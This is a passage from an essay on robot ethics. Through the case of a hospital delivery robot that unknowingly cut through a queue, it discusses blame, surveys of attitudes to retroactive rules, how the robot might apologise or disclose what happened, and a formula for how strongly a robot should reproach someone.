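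A person who didn't bother to ask might be lazy in FitzPatrick's sense, but a delivery robot probably can't be lazy, or know it is doing wrong in the way Zimmerman and Rosen require. The people who build and use it can be lazy, and they can knowingly do wrong. If its engineers knew that it couldn't recognise queues and the hospital sent it onto a crowded ward anyway, the chain in Zimmerman and Rosen's argument leads back to a decision that somebody made knowingly.

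### What people think of retroactive rules

People other than lawyers also dislike retroactive law. In *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,054 people in 11 countries, including Brazil, Cambodia, Poland and the United States. Participants chose between opposite statements about eight principles that Fuller thought laws should meet, such as being published and not punishing acts that were legal at the time. One group judged whether any actual laws violate these principles, and the other judged whether any laws could.

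The second group accepted violations less readily than the first, although logically it should have accepted them at least as readily, since anything that exists must be possible. The estimated chance that a participant would uphold a principle was 54% for actual laws and 81% for possible ones. People tended to say that there couldn't be laws of a kind that many others said already existed. The difference appeared for each of the eight principles and in every country, though it was modest in India and the United Kingdom and large in Brazil and Poland.

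One explanation is that people heard "there could not be such laws" as "there should not be". Participants who judged possible laws reported thinking more about right and wrong, but the gap was almost as large, at 50% against 78%, among a minority who said they had not been thinking about what laws ought to be like. In an earlier American study that Hannikainen and colleagues describe, the gap reversed when the same people considered actual and possible laws together, and they said that laws often follow the principles but could violate them. The belief that retroactive laws are impossible may therefore be a quick reaction that people correct once they see the comparison.

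The experiment asked about law in general, so it doesn't show how harshly people would judge someone who broke a rule before it existed, let alone an unwritten one. In Cushman's experiments, a person's beliefs about whether an act would cause harm mattered more for blame than anything else. This suggests that people would be lenient toward someone who didn't know about a norm, but a person can know exactly what will happen when he walks through a gap and still not know that anybody minds.

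A better test for the ward would tell one group that a visitor cut through before the norm began, another that he did so while it was in force but hidden from him, and a third that he did so knowing about it. Each group would rate separately whether he broke a norm and how much blame he deserves. If people distinguish the two judgements, the hidden norm should raise ratings of norm-breaking much more than ratings of blame. Repeating the test with a robot would show whether people make the same allowance for machines.

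### What to do about an old violation

Even if nobody is to blame for the crossings, the robot has to decide how to respond to what it has learned. Some responses make sense regardless of the history, while others depend on it.

| Response | If the norm was in force all morning | If it began at 09:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop cutting through | Yes | Yes |
| Make up for any harm | Yes | Yes |
| Apologise for breaking the norm | Yes, briefly | No |
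| Tell the staff | Yes, including what it knew at the time | Only if the change affects deliveries |
| Reproach the visitor | Only if he was probably to blame | No |

Stopping requires only a belief about the present, and adds a few seconds to each of the robot's trips. Repair doesn't depend on blame either. A guest who breaks a cup by accident will usually offer to replace it, and his hosts don't take the offer as an admission of fault. At 09:10 there was probably nothing to repair. If the robot had knocked over someone's bag, it should have fetched help to pick it up, whatever people on the ward thought about queues.

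An apology is more delicate, because it implies that the speaker did something wrong. If the norm is new, an apology would mislead listeners about the ward's past standards. If the norm is old, the robot could say, "I cut through here earlier. I didn't know that people go round, and I will from now on." The robot would then be admitting the act and giving its excuse without pretending to be ashamed, as the robot in Lee and colleagues' experiment did. An apology also doesn't show that the robot has learned anything, so the staff should judge it by the route it takes afterwards.

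Disclosure helps when other people can act on the information. The staff may want to correct the map that all the hospital's robots use, or put up a sign. The report should include both the robot's estimate at the time and its present one, so that the staff can see whether the robot should have asked. It doesn't have to name the visitor who crossed at 09:00, since the staff can fix the map without knowing who he was.

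### Should the robot reproach the visitor?

To reproach someone fairly, a robot has to know why they acted as they did. In Briggs's *Blame, What is it Good For?*, a delivery robot called Postie asks an employee, Bob, to deliver some of its parcels, and an urgent one never arrives. What Postie should do next depends more on why this happened than on how bad the result was.

| What happened to the parcel | What Postie should do |
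|---|---|
| Bob stole it | Avoid relying on him and report the theft |
| Bob forgot it | Hesitate to give him anything urgent |
| Bob couldn't get into a secure office | Stop giving him deliveries to restricted areas |
| Bob took it to someone with a similar name | Expect him to need help with names |
| Bob delivered it and someone else took it | Think no worse of him |

Briggs objects that existing computer models of blame produce only a single score. That score might be much the same for forgetting and for misreading a name, although the two call for different responses. The visitor at 09:00 could likewise have ignored the norm, failed to notice it, or been hurrying to a relative who had collapsed. Suppose the robot is 94% sure that the norm was in force, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the visitor knew or should have known about it and a 90% chance that he had no good reason to cut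 through. The chance that he was to blame is then 0.94 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 42%, so a reproach would more likely than not be unfair, even though the robot is nearly certain that he broke a norm.

It might also reproach him by accident. Briggs points out that "This package has not been delivered yet" is meant as a tactful hint but can sound like a complaint, and cites research in which people found such hints ruder than direct requests. "People here have always gone round" could also sound like a complaint to a visitor who has just walked through the gap.

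If the robot does decide to speak, it has to choose how strongly. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, propose a deliberately simple formula for this, which adds up the effects on everyone who hears the remark, including the offender:

value = sum of (|A − B| − |A − C|) − sum of (I × F)

A is how serious the violation really was, B is how serious the listener thought it was, and C is how serious the remark makes it sound. The first sum therefore rewards a remark for correcting people's mistakes and penalises it for creating new ones. F is the embarrassment the remark causes the offender, and I is how much he cares about that listener's opinion.

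Suppose cutting through rates 2 out of 10 for seriousness, and I is 1 for every listener. A mild remark conveys a seriousness of 2 and has an F of 0.3, while a harsh one conveys 6 and has an F of 2. The four people in the queue already know how serious cutting through is.

| Situation | Remark | Correction | Embarrassment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor thinks it's fine, queue listening | Mild | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
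| Visitor thinks it's fine, queue listening | Harsh | −18 | −10 | −28 |
| Visitor thinks it's fine, nobody else listening | Mild | 2 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Visitor already knows, queue listening | Mild | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Saying nothing scores 0, so the robot should speak to an ignorant visitor mildly and preferably in private. The last row is odd because the visitor who knowingly broke the norm is the most to blame, yet the formula recommends leaving him alone. It counts only the information in a rebuke, and he has nothing to learn. Wen and Williams recognise that embarrassment may sometimes do good, for instance by helping people cultivate a sense of shame or by letting victims see someone object. They also warn that a robot that counted this as a benefit might go looking for people to shame.

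They list several kinds of listener that the formula ignores, including people who have unknowingly done the same thing and may feel accused as well. On the ward, the robot itself did the same thing. It cut through ten minutes after the visitor, partly because nobody had objected to him, so he could fairly reply that it has no business lecturing him. To find him again, the robot would also have to recognise him among everyone who has passed through since, which is the sort of surveillance Wen and Williams fear from robots that police norms.

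If he comes back and heads for the gap, the robot can say, "There's a queue here, but you can get round the end." This helps him whether or not he knew at 09:00, and the robot doesn't have to decide whether he was to blame.
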